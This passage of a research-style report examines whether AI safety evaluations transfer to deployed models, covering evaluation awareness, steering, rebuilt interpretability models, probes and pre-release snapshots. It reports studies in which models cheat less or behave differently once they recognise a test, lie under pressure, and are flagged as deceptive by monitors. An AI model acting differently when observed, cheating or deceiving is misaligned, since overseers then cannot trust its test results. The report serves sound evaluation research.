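Anthropic offers two interpretations of the rise in misbehaviour. Real use may contain fewer signs of a test, in which case Opus 4.6 may cooperate with misuse more often than the audit indicated, and the steered model would better predict the deployed model's behaviour. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. Real attempts at misuse often look contrived too, so they would raise the same suspicion, and steering would have disabled a safeguard that works in deployment.

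The readings lead to different predictions about real traffic. If the second is right, the test direction should be about as active during real misuse attempts as during audits. A developer could measure this only with deployment data. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues more generally that even indirect measures of test awareness, such as probes and written reasoning, need deployment data to validate them. Data from a previous model would help, assuming the new one reacts to the same cues.

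Results from newer models make it even harder to guess which way the correction should go. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's went from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from a single, rather obvious environment. If it holds more widely, audits that Fable 5.2 recognizes as behavioural tests will make it look more honest than it is.

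Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective moved its score substantially in the other.

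The two findings are compatible, because peralice's line revealed the test's objective as well as the fact that it was a test. If the model's behavior depends on knowing the objective, steering against a general sense of being tested may suppress the wrong thing. A model that misbehaves because it mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence needs to understand the task correctly, and making it less suspicious might not correct the mistake.

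A steered run is therefore more useful for finding out whether a result depends on test awareness than for estimating the true rate of a behaviour in the product. If behaviour hardly changes when awareness clearly falls, the original result is more credible. If it changes a lot, the tester knows that the original figure is unreliable but not what should replace it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

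In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether choices linked to test awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. These percentages don't measure the size of the effect, since many of the choices could be trivial or a few could decide the audit.

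Outside testers can rarely steer a model, because steering requires access to its activations. In a discussion of the Opus 4.6 results on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one contributor guessed that Apollo Research, an outside tester, lacked this access. The contributor also suggested that steering may become a requirement for alignment tests of all future models.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and make the test more realistic. The method in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes de-identified conversations with a recently deployed model, keeps their beginnings fixed and uses them to simulate how a new model would behave in the same situations. This avoids any difference between the tested and deployed models that steering would introduce, and it gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the conversations come from users of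 the earlier model, so they may not include things people will try only once a more capable model is available.

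## Models rebuilt so that an interpretability tool works

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but interpretability researchers sometimes need a larger change because their tools don't work on parts of an ordinary network. They retrain the network without those parts, train a simpler network from the start, or replace parts of the original with an approximation that people can read. Their claims about the rebuilt network are usually mechanism claims. Most rebuilt models predict text nearly as well as the originals, but comparisons of their internals have found large differences.

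### How layer normalization spoils attribution

Nearly all language models are *transformers*. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result to it. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, called a *logit*. Since layers only add to the stream, it ought to be possible to split a logit into one contribution from each component. *Layer normalization* prevents this. Before each layer reads the stream x, and once more before the final conversion, the model computes:

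LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the numbers in x and σ is their standard deviation. Each entry of the result is multiplied by the matching entry of the learned list γ, then shifted by that of β. Researchers can fold μ, γ and β into the neighbouring weights, but not σ, because it differs from token to token and depends on the outputs of all the earlier layers.

Suppose the whole stream contributes 20 to the correct token's score before division by σ, and one component supplies 4 of that 20. If σ is 10, the logit is 20 / 10 = 2.0. The usual shortcut, *direct logit attribution*, keeps σ at 10 and gives the component's effect as 4 / 10 = 0.4. But if the component's output is the whole stream scaled by one fifth, removing it also shrinks σ to 8. The logit is still 16 / 8 = 2.0, so the component's true direct effect is zero.

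Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models. Across its attention heads, the shortcut missed the true direct effect by an average of 49 percent of that effect's average size. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 30 to 66 percent, but even a 30 percent error is serious for anyone trying to work out which component produced an answer.

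### Taking it out of GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues replaced σ, the standard deviation used in layer normalization, with a constant, its average over a batch of text. This makes the layer a linear step. Doing this everywhere at once damages the model beyond repair, so they did it gradually. They first removed the normalization before each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, working from the first layer to the last. They then removed it from the inputs that determine which tokens each attention head attends to, then from the inputs that determine what the head copies, and finally from the step before the logits. After each removal, they fine-tuned the model for a few steps to restore its performance. They also added a loss term that encouraged the residual stream to have a similar standard deviation at every position.

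Heimersheim had already removed LayerNorm from the smallest GPT-2 in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes, up to 1.5 billion weights, and the largest took 26 GPU-hours. For each size, they also trained a control that kept its normalization, using the same number of steps and learning rates. The table gives each model's loss, the average of −log(probability of the actual next token), on filtered web text and other documents.

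| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The rebuilt models lose between 0.03 and 0.10 against the originals. The control shows that fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.073 of the 0.081 lost in the Large model, while most of the loss in the Small model comes from removing normalization. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap to the control. These losses are small but not trivial, since Heimersheim estimated that a loss of 0.05 in the smallest GPT-2 is comparable to shrinking it from 117 million to 93 million weights.

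The filter, which removed passages with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, matters a great deal for the largest model. On the unfiltered text, the rebuilt GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Three passages caused all of the increase in the average, with losses of up to 5 million on a single token. In each, the high losses began at a character such as a tab or form feed directly after a line break. One likely explanation is that dividing by σ had scaled down unusually large values, which dividing by a constant does not do. These failures should concern safety researchers more than the average loss suggests, because many jailbreaks also consist of strings that the model rarely saw in training.

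### What changed inside

| Measurement | Original | Control | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution error, Small | 49% | 58% | 0% |
| Peak length of the first token's stream, Medium | about 3,600 | about 3,600 | about 300 to 500 |
| Heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention | 55.3% | – | 45.3% |
| Calibration error, Medium | 0.019 | – | 0.034 |
| Calibration error, XL | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

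With a constant divisor, the shortcut equals the true direct effect, so the attribution error is necessarily zero. The tool is therefore exact, but only for the rebuilt model. Someone who measures a head's contribution there and attributes it to the original model replaces one source of error with another, the difference between the two models. To check whether the result holds for the original, they would have to remove that head from it and measure the effect.

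A second tool, *attribution patching*, uses a derivative to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. Many researchers had blamed layer normalization for its errors. But on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out who received an object, the estimates were no more accurate in the rebuilt model than in the control. This result is informative about the original model, because removing the suspected cause left the errors in place. The estimates also looked very similar layer by layer in all three versions, which is modest evidence that the versions handle this task in roughly the same places.

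Attention changed more. In ordinary transformers, many heads direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an *attention sink*. The residual stream vector at that position is also several times longer than at other positions. In the rebuilt model, the extra length disappeared and the share of heads with this pattern dropped by ten percentage points. Fine-tuning may explain part of that drop, since only the length has a control figure. The additional loss term also discourages long vectors, although the length changed in the same way in runs without it. Whatever the cause, a study of attention sinks in the rebuilt GPT-2 would describe a different phenomenon from the one in the original.

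Calibration is the clearest failure. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives 70 percent probability. Ordinary GPT-2 models adjust their confidence partly through a few *confidence neurons* in the last MLP, which add large values to the stream without favouring any token. Suppose two candidate tokens are 40 points apart before the division by σ. With σ at 10, their logits differ by 4 and the leading token gets 98.2 percent. If a confidence neuron raises σ to 12.5, the difference shrinks to 3.2 and the probability to 96.1 percent. When the divisor is constant, the neuron can't make the model less certain in this way without changing its answer.

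Baroni and colleagues used the size and direction of neurons' weights to identify the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, and found the same three in all three versions of the model. Fixing those neurons at their average values made the original more confident and the control somewhat less so, but had no effect on the rebuilt model. Neurons that look the same in two models can therefore differ in what they do, which is a warning for any mechanism claim that depends on finding matching parts. Confidence neurons also don't account for the whole loss of calibration. Switching them off in the GPT-2 Small control gave it the same average uncertainty as the rebuilt model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

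Some findings hold for the original anyway. For example, the rebuilt models prove that a language model of this quality can work without layer normalization. It is still uncertain whether a detailed circuit found in a rebuilt model exists in the original. Heimersheim wrote that nobody knew whether such insights would transfer, and Baroni and colleagues recommend caution because the internals are similar but not the same.

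### The same loss with half the same heads

A direct comparison of circuits comes from another kind of rebuilding. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned models so that their attention heads connect as few pairs of tokens as possible. The training problem is:

minimize the expected number of connections, subject to loss ≤ τ

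The researchers set the loss limit just above the original model's loss, at 3.50 for GPT-2 (original 3.48) and 2.29 for the 7-billion-weight OLMo (original 2.25). The rebuilt models stayed within 0.01 of these targets and used only 0.22 and 0.44 percent of the possible connections. Explaining most of a rebuilt model's preference for the right answer on a simple task took up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections than in the original.

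Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads of dense and sparse GPT-2 by importance on two tasks. Only 40 to 50 percent of the top heads were the same in both models. For individual connections within matching heads, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for heads paired at random. They do not consider this a defect, because they wanted training to reorganize the computation into something simpler. But it limits what researchers can infer about the original model from the simpler circuit. A researcher who assumed that the sparse model's most important heads were also the most important in the original would be wrong about roughly half of them, even though the two models have almost the same loss.

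### Training a sparse network from the start

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The models started dense and became sparser during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

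For each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to about 86 percent probability for the right answer. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The quotation mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies that type to the end of the string.

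Single weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a readable rule for up to 20 to 30 percent of the nonzero weights with a large effect in sparse models, compared with 0 to 3 percent in dense ones. Most of the important weights in the sparse models still have no such explanation.

Unlike GPT-2 without normalization, a sparse model is not made from an existing model, so it can't be compared with an original, only with dense models of similar ability. One experiment suggests that some findings carry over to these dense models. The sparse model's circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same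 error in the dense models. This is a test of transfer because the prediction came from the sparse circuit and could have failed on the dense models. The dense models may still fail on long lists for a different reason.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains one model design, with about 416 million weights, at five levels of sparsity from dense to 90 percent sparse, on a task from computer-checked mathematics. Varying the sparsity is a sensible control for testing whether a circuit comes from the task or from the sparsity constraint. However, even the sparsest model keeps 10 percent of its weights, about a hundred times the share kept by OpenAI's sparsest models.

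### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to tie a sparse model to a particular dense one. They trained it together with *bridges*, small translators placed before every attention block and every MLP. At each point, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. Besides the ordinary prediction loss, training has three goals:

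1. Each translation should match the activations that the other model really has at that point.
2. If the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model finishes the computation, the output should match the dense model's.
3. The same should hold when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

The second and third goals compare outputs using KL divergence. A four-layer model has eight of these blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix blocks from the two models. Training covers only mixes that switch models once, so a bridged pair's outputs could still diverge when the computation switches between the models more than once.

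They tested the bridges in two cases, both on the same four-layer dense model. In the first, the model was given code containing a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They took the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type, calculated the change that would make it indicate a single quotation mark, and translated that change through the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second case, they used a different sparse model and changed a channel that encodes whether a line such as "while True" should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

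These tests show that the translated change can alter something at that point in the dense model in the predicted direction, but not that the model computes the result by the same steps. The researchers also chose the channels by hand, and two successes on tiny models are little evidence of how often the procedure would fail. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Computation is the larger obstacle to using this on a shipped model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They therefore suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important prompts, such as those involving refusal or deception. Such a model might help explain a refusal without explaining the rest of the network. It could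 also miss what the shipped model does on other prompts.

### A small circuit can misdescribe its own model

One can ask whether a sparse model's circuit exists in the sparse model itself before asking whether it exists in a dense model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and then found several ways the search for a small circuit goes wrong.

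One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to produce "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 units did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units. Although larger, the 30-unit circuit is still very small for an ability we have no reason to expect in the model. The search apparently assembled it from parts that do other things.

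Another test compared how circuits and the full model generalize. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. The full model gives the right word an average probability of 81 percent when both people have the same gender, so it can't be relying on that shortcut. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 met the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and scored near zero on the same-gender prompts.

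Layer normalization contributes to the problem. When the search removes most of a network, less is left in the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller σ and a weak signal for the right answer looks strong. Holding σ at its values from the full model is only a partial fix. It made the circuits much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

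Drori set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues used average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori's conclusion also applies only to the search method, not to whether training sparse models is worthwhile. The experiments do show two reasons why a finding from a sparse model may not hold for a shipped model. The circuit may not match the sparse model, and the sparse model may not match the dense one, and a circuit's readability is not evidence of either match.

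### Replacing parts of the model while it runs

A third approach leaves the original's weights alone and builds a readable substitute for some of its parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a commercial product. They replaced the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This is a separate network with up to 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. The features in layer k read the residual stream there and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

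aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here xₖ is the stream at layer k, Eₖ and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training brings the reconstruction ŷₗ close to the real MLP output yₗ and penalizes active features, so that only a few are active on each token.

When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the resulting substitute chose the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a substitute that differs this often on such prompts is good only for rough guidance. Errors accumulate from layer to layer because the transcoder was trained on the original's activations but receives the substitute's.

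For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They run the original, record the error at each layer and add it back:

yₗ = ŷₗ + errorₗ

They also freeze the attention patterns and each σ at their values for that prompt. The outputs now match exactly, but this is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms are set to make them match and would do so even if the features explained nothing. In the resulting model, every influence of one feature on another is a sum of simple products, so researchers can draw these influences as an *attribution graph* and remove the weakest.

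### Checking a predicted intervention on the original

An attribution graph predicts what will happen if someone changes a feature. To test whether these predictions transfer to the original model, Ameisen and colleagues make the change there. For example, the research model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from each word to features for its first letter, and from there to features for "DA" and "DAG". When the researchers reversed the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics", the features for "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted.

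One test used Claude 3.5 Haiku on the sum 36 + 59. The graph has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which parts of the computation are separate, but it could not be relied on to predict the exact answer after an intervention.

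This is stronger evidence than any comparison of outputs, because the prediction could have failed on the model that people used. Three choices make it weaker than it looks:

- The interventions hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't reveal an effect that works by changing where the model looks. The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its influence runs through attention.
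- For the acronym prompt, they picked the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect on the answer.
- They describe the agreement as qualitative, with some deviations.

Freezing σ also reintroduces the approximation from the start of this section, which Baroni and colleagues found to be badly wrong for direct effects in GPT-2 Small. Their error figure does not carry over to Haiku, but it is a good reason to measure the effect of a whole intervention with normalization running, in addition to the influence that the graph assigns.

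Some errors may remain even when the rebuilt model closely matches the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy network for logical operations, where the true steps were known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behaviour. Because each feature can write directly to later layers, the transcoder can skip the intermediate result. In a safety investigation, that result could be the important part. If a model refuses because of an internal representation that it is being tested, a graph that leads straight from prompt to refusal would leave out that representation. Changing the prompt features would still have the predicted effect, so only an intervention on the missing step could expose the error.

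Arora, Wu and colleagues avoid the need for a substitute model by tracing circuits through the original model's own MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that these neurons describe the computation as sparsely as the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If the result holds for large models, tracing circuits this way would remove one source of mismatch, although a traced circuit could still misdescribe the model in the ways that Drori found.

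### Tools trained on one version and used on another

Training a large dictionary is expensive, so a developer who has one for a base model will want to keep using it after post-training. The developer will also want to keep using steering vectors and *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. Each tool is then used on a model that has changed since the tool was made.

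A probe with weights w gives an activation x the score w · x + b and raises an alarm above some threshold. If fine-tuning adds a constant shift c to the activations, every score changes by the same amount:

new score = old score + w · c

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 on harmless texts and 2 on harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. The probe catches 84 percent of harmful texts and raises false alarms on 16 percent of harmless ones. If the shift between model versions lowers every score by 1, the probe catches only 50 percent of harmful texts, with false alarms on 2 percent of harmless ones. The gap between the two averages is unchanged, so a measure of ranking alone would show no loss. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant shift even on unrelated text. With a few hundred labelled examples from the new version, a developer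 could correct the threshold without retraining the probe.

A reused autoencoder can instead miss new features, which end up in its reconstruction error because its dictionary describes what the earlier version of the model represented. If the dictionary explained 90 percent of the variation in the old activations, and fine-tuning adds a new direction with 1 percent as much variation as those activations had, the figure drops to about 89 percent. A developer would probably accept that, yet the new direction may represent the behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. Good average reconstruction therefore suggests that the old features still work, but it is poor evidence that there are no important new ones.

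Features learned from the original model may still work in the rebuilt one. Heimersheim cites 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders trained on base models usually still worked on chat models. Transfer is harder when the architecture changes. In GPT-2 Medium without normalization, the first token's residual stream vector is about a tenth of its original length, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model would receive much smaller activations at that position than it did in training.

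A steering vector taken from one model works in another only if both represent the concept in the same direction. Versions of one base model may share directions, but pruning had moved the refusal direction in most of the models that Chhabra and Khalili tested. Networks trained from different random starts have no common coordinates, so a vector from one has no meaning in the other until it is translated. Bridges supply this translation, with uneven results in two tests on the same small dense model. The translated vector for quotation marks worked well, but the one for colons, which came from a different sparse model, worked only partly. If a vector has no effect on a new version of a model, the behaviour may no longer depend on that concept, or the model may now represent it in another direction. Only a fresh search for the direction in the new version can show which is true.

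## Snapshots taken before release and sibling models

A snapshot from late in training is usually the closest available stand-in for the shipped model. It has the same architecture and nearly the same weights, and nobody has altered it to make a test possible. Developers therefore often assume that test results from the snapshot also hold for the shipped model. They make a similar assumption about *siblings*, models released under one family name. Some siblings share the same weights and differ only in how much computation they use per answer, while others have different weights. Published results give reasons to check both assumptions.

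### Why testers receive unfinished models

Serious testing takes weeks, and developers keep training in the meantime. OpenAI gave outside red-teamers a series of o1 snapshots from October to early December 2024, and released the model on December 5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested two snapshots of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, two weeks before its release.

If testers find a serious flaw and the developer trains it away, the result is a new snapshot that nobody has tested, even if the developer froze the weights until every tester had finished. Any developer that acts on its test results therefore has to decide how much to retest after the last change.

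An unfinished model may already be deployed to the developer's own staff. OpenAI employees, for example, used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 for coding. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now requires alignment tests before such internal use. The test results apply directly to the version staff use, but may not hold for the public release.

### The o1 case

In the current system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) lists two snapshots, a near-final one and the December 5 release. The company ran its tests of refusals, jailbreaks, false statements and bias on the release. External red teaming and the tests for dangerous capabilities used the near-final snapshot. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, also had access to an earlier version.

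Between the near-final snapshot and the release, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and formatting requests. It called these incremental post-training improvements, noted that the base model was the same, and "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable". This argument relies on the type of change made, and OpenAI cited no test run on both snapshots to support it.

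OpenAI added the explanation on December 19, two weeks after the release. In the opening sections of the original version, OpenAI (2024) had written only that figures for the production model "may vary slightly". The card does not cover the improved o1 that the company launched on December 17.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) had already objected that OpenAI was using tests of a weaker model to show that a stronger one was safe. He quoted an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who confirmed that the dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon argued that these tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But a weaker checkpoint is the wrong choice for that purpose, because testing it can miss dangers in the released model.

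OpenAI's own results strengthen the objection. With 12 attempts at each security challenge, the near-final o1 did worse than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September.

| Security challenges solved | o1-preview | Near-final o1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school level | 50% | 46% |
| University level | 25% | 13% |
| Professional level | 16% | 13% |

OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. The company improved instruction following after taking the near-final snapshot, so by its own account the late changes affected something that had lowered the scores. METR's results suggest the same problem, since it estimated that about 70 percent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

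The risk ratings may still have been right. OpenAI rated o1 low for cybersecurity, and o1-preview had scored higher and received the same rating, so o1 could have improved somewhat and still been rated low. But o1-preview's scores do not set an upper limit on the released o1, which Roon described as better in every meaningful way. OpenAI describes its dangerous-capability results as a lower bound.

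OpenAI used the released model to measure rates, such as how often it refuses requests. It used the weaker snapshot to estimate the upper limits of the model's capabilities, although these estimates most need a test model as capable as the release. If OpenAI could repeat only a few of the dangerous-capability tests on the released model, the obvious choices were those that had depended on instruction following.

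Without a list of snapshots, even careful readers can attribute results to the wrong one. Mowshowitz wrongly assumed that the refusal tests had used the earlier snapshot and that METR had the final model. The card also remains unclear about which model one test used. OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged 0.17 percent of o1's responses as deceptive, but describes the monitored replies as o1-preview's. This conflicts with its later list, which assigns tests of the model's written reasoning to the December 5 release.

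Government tests are also hard to match to a specific snapshot. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* identifies the model that the US and UK AI safety institutes tested as the o1 released on December 5, but OpenAI's system card describes it as "a version of the o1 model".

### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's card for a later model, o3-mini, is more specific. OpenAI used results from a near-final snapshot only for the red teaming and two human-scored persuasion tests, and ran everything else on the launched model. Fewer results therefore depend on an untested assumption, and readers can see which ones.

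xAI's practice has changed as well. It ran every test in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a near-final snapshot and gave no account of what changed afterwards. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company's own results come from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. Outside testers, however, received an early snapshot, which they checked for weak refusals, deception and scheming. xAI published none of their results in the card, so readers cannot tell whether they found problems, or whether xAI fixed them before release.

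OpenAI often gives outside testers a model snapshot that it calls "representative". The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses the word for the near-final versions given to Apollo Research and to Irregular, a security company. OpenAI also uses it for the versions of GPT-5.5 given to Apollo and to government institutes in the United States and Britain. It does not say how much a "representative" snapshot can differ from the released model.

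SecureBio's arrangement for GPT-5.5 was more informative. OpenAI disclosed that SecureBio's snapshots differed slightly from the deployed model, and SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the deployed version and report any differences. The rerun would test whether the snapshot results transfer to the deployed model, but too late to affect the release decision.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards. The institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate red-teaming campaigns, but this does not show whether it blocked the institute's jailbreak.

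Anthropic normally takes its figures for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from the final snapshots, but for dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4.6 it used the highest score from several snapshots.

Taking the highest score across snapshots tends to overestimate capability, because some scores are high by chance. Suppose four snapshots each have a true success rate of 40 percent, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will average about 45 percent. This bias is acceptable when estimating a ceiling, since it errs on the side of caution by making the model look more dangerous than it is.

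### Siblings with the same weights and more computing

GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power for each answer and works along several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could change the risks or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found this approach acceptable in most cases.

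Pro did better than GPT-5.5 on some of the tests that OpenAI ran on both. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 and Pro scored 39.26, so Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was about six times GPT-5.5's. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate any jump of 30 percent. It measured jumps in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 was far below the threshold. The relative increase was 27 percent, which would have been just below it.

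On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80 percent when OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67 percent. Someone who used GPT-5.5 as a proxy for Pro would have wrongly concluded that Pro was below the baseline. The difference did not affect the safeguards, because OpenAI already treated the whole launch as High capability in biology.

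Tests with repeated attempts give an idea of how much extra computing might raise a model's success rate. On the British institute's expert-level cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7 percent of the time with one attempt and solved 90.5 percent of tasks at least once in five attempts. A product that makes five attempts would have to recognize the successful one, so it might gain less than those 24 points. The margins of error are also wide, at about 16 points for one attempt and 13 for five.

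OpenAI's approach is easier to defend on the most important cybersecurity question, whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level. To answer it, the company ran long attacks on real software, pursuing many lines of investigation in parallel. These tests cover some of what Pro's extra computing might add, though they are not the same as testing Pro.

Critics had complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card, because the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover it. In that card's introduction, OpenAI identifies GPT-5.4 Thinking as the subject and does not present the results as a proxy for Pro. The statement about GPT-5.5 Pro, published seven weeks later, is an improvement because readers can see which assumption OpenAI is making and compare it with the tests on Pro.

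Other developers have the same problem with modes of a single model. Grok 4.20 can answer as one agent or as several working together. Results were mostly close on the tests xAI ran in both modes. For example, jailbreaks by users succeeded 1 percent of the time with one agent and 2 percent with several. The gap was larger for overconfidence, where the calibration error rose from 0.19 to 0.26.

xAI tested dangerous capabilities only in single-agent mode, even though it attributes part of the model's strong benchmark performance to its multi-agent abilities. If using several agents also improves performance on the dangerous-capability tests, the single-agent results underestimate the model's maximum capability. xAI also omitted a multi-agent result for its deception test, which it says replaces the system prompt and so interferes with the instructions each agent needs.

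Turning reasoning off can matter even more. On a set of questions that pressured it to lie, Grok 4 Fast answered dishonestly 47 percent of the time with reasoning and 63 percent without. Adding an instruction to be truthful reduced these rates to 21 and 54 percent, which widened the gap from 16 points to 33. A developer who tested the instruction only with reasoning on would greatly overestimate its effect with reasoning off.

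### Siblings with weights of their own

A shared name is weaker evidence that sibling models behave alike when their weights differ. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High capability in cybersecurity and biology, but adapted the safeguards to each one. Models with the same rating can still differ in ability because each level covers a wide range.

Results for one sibling model can fail to apply to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra and Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. If OpenAI had tested only Sol and applied the results to Astra, it would have missed Astra's High rating for self-improvement. Applying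 Astra's results to Sol would have been a more cautious error, because it would have overstated Sol's abilities.

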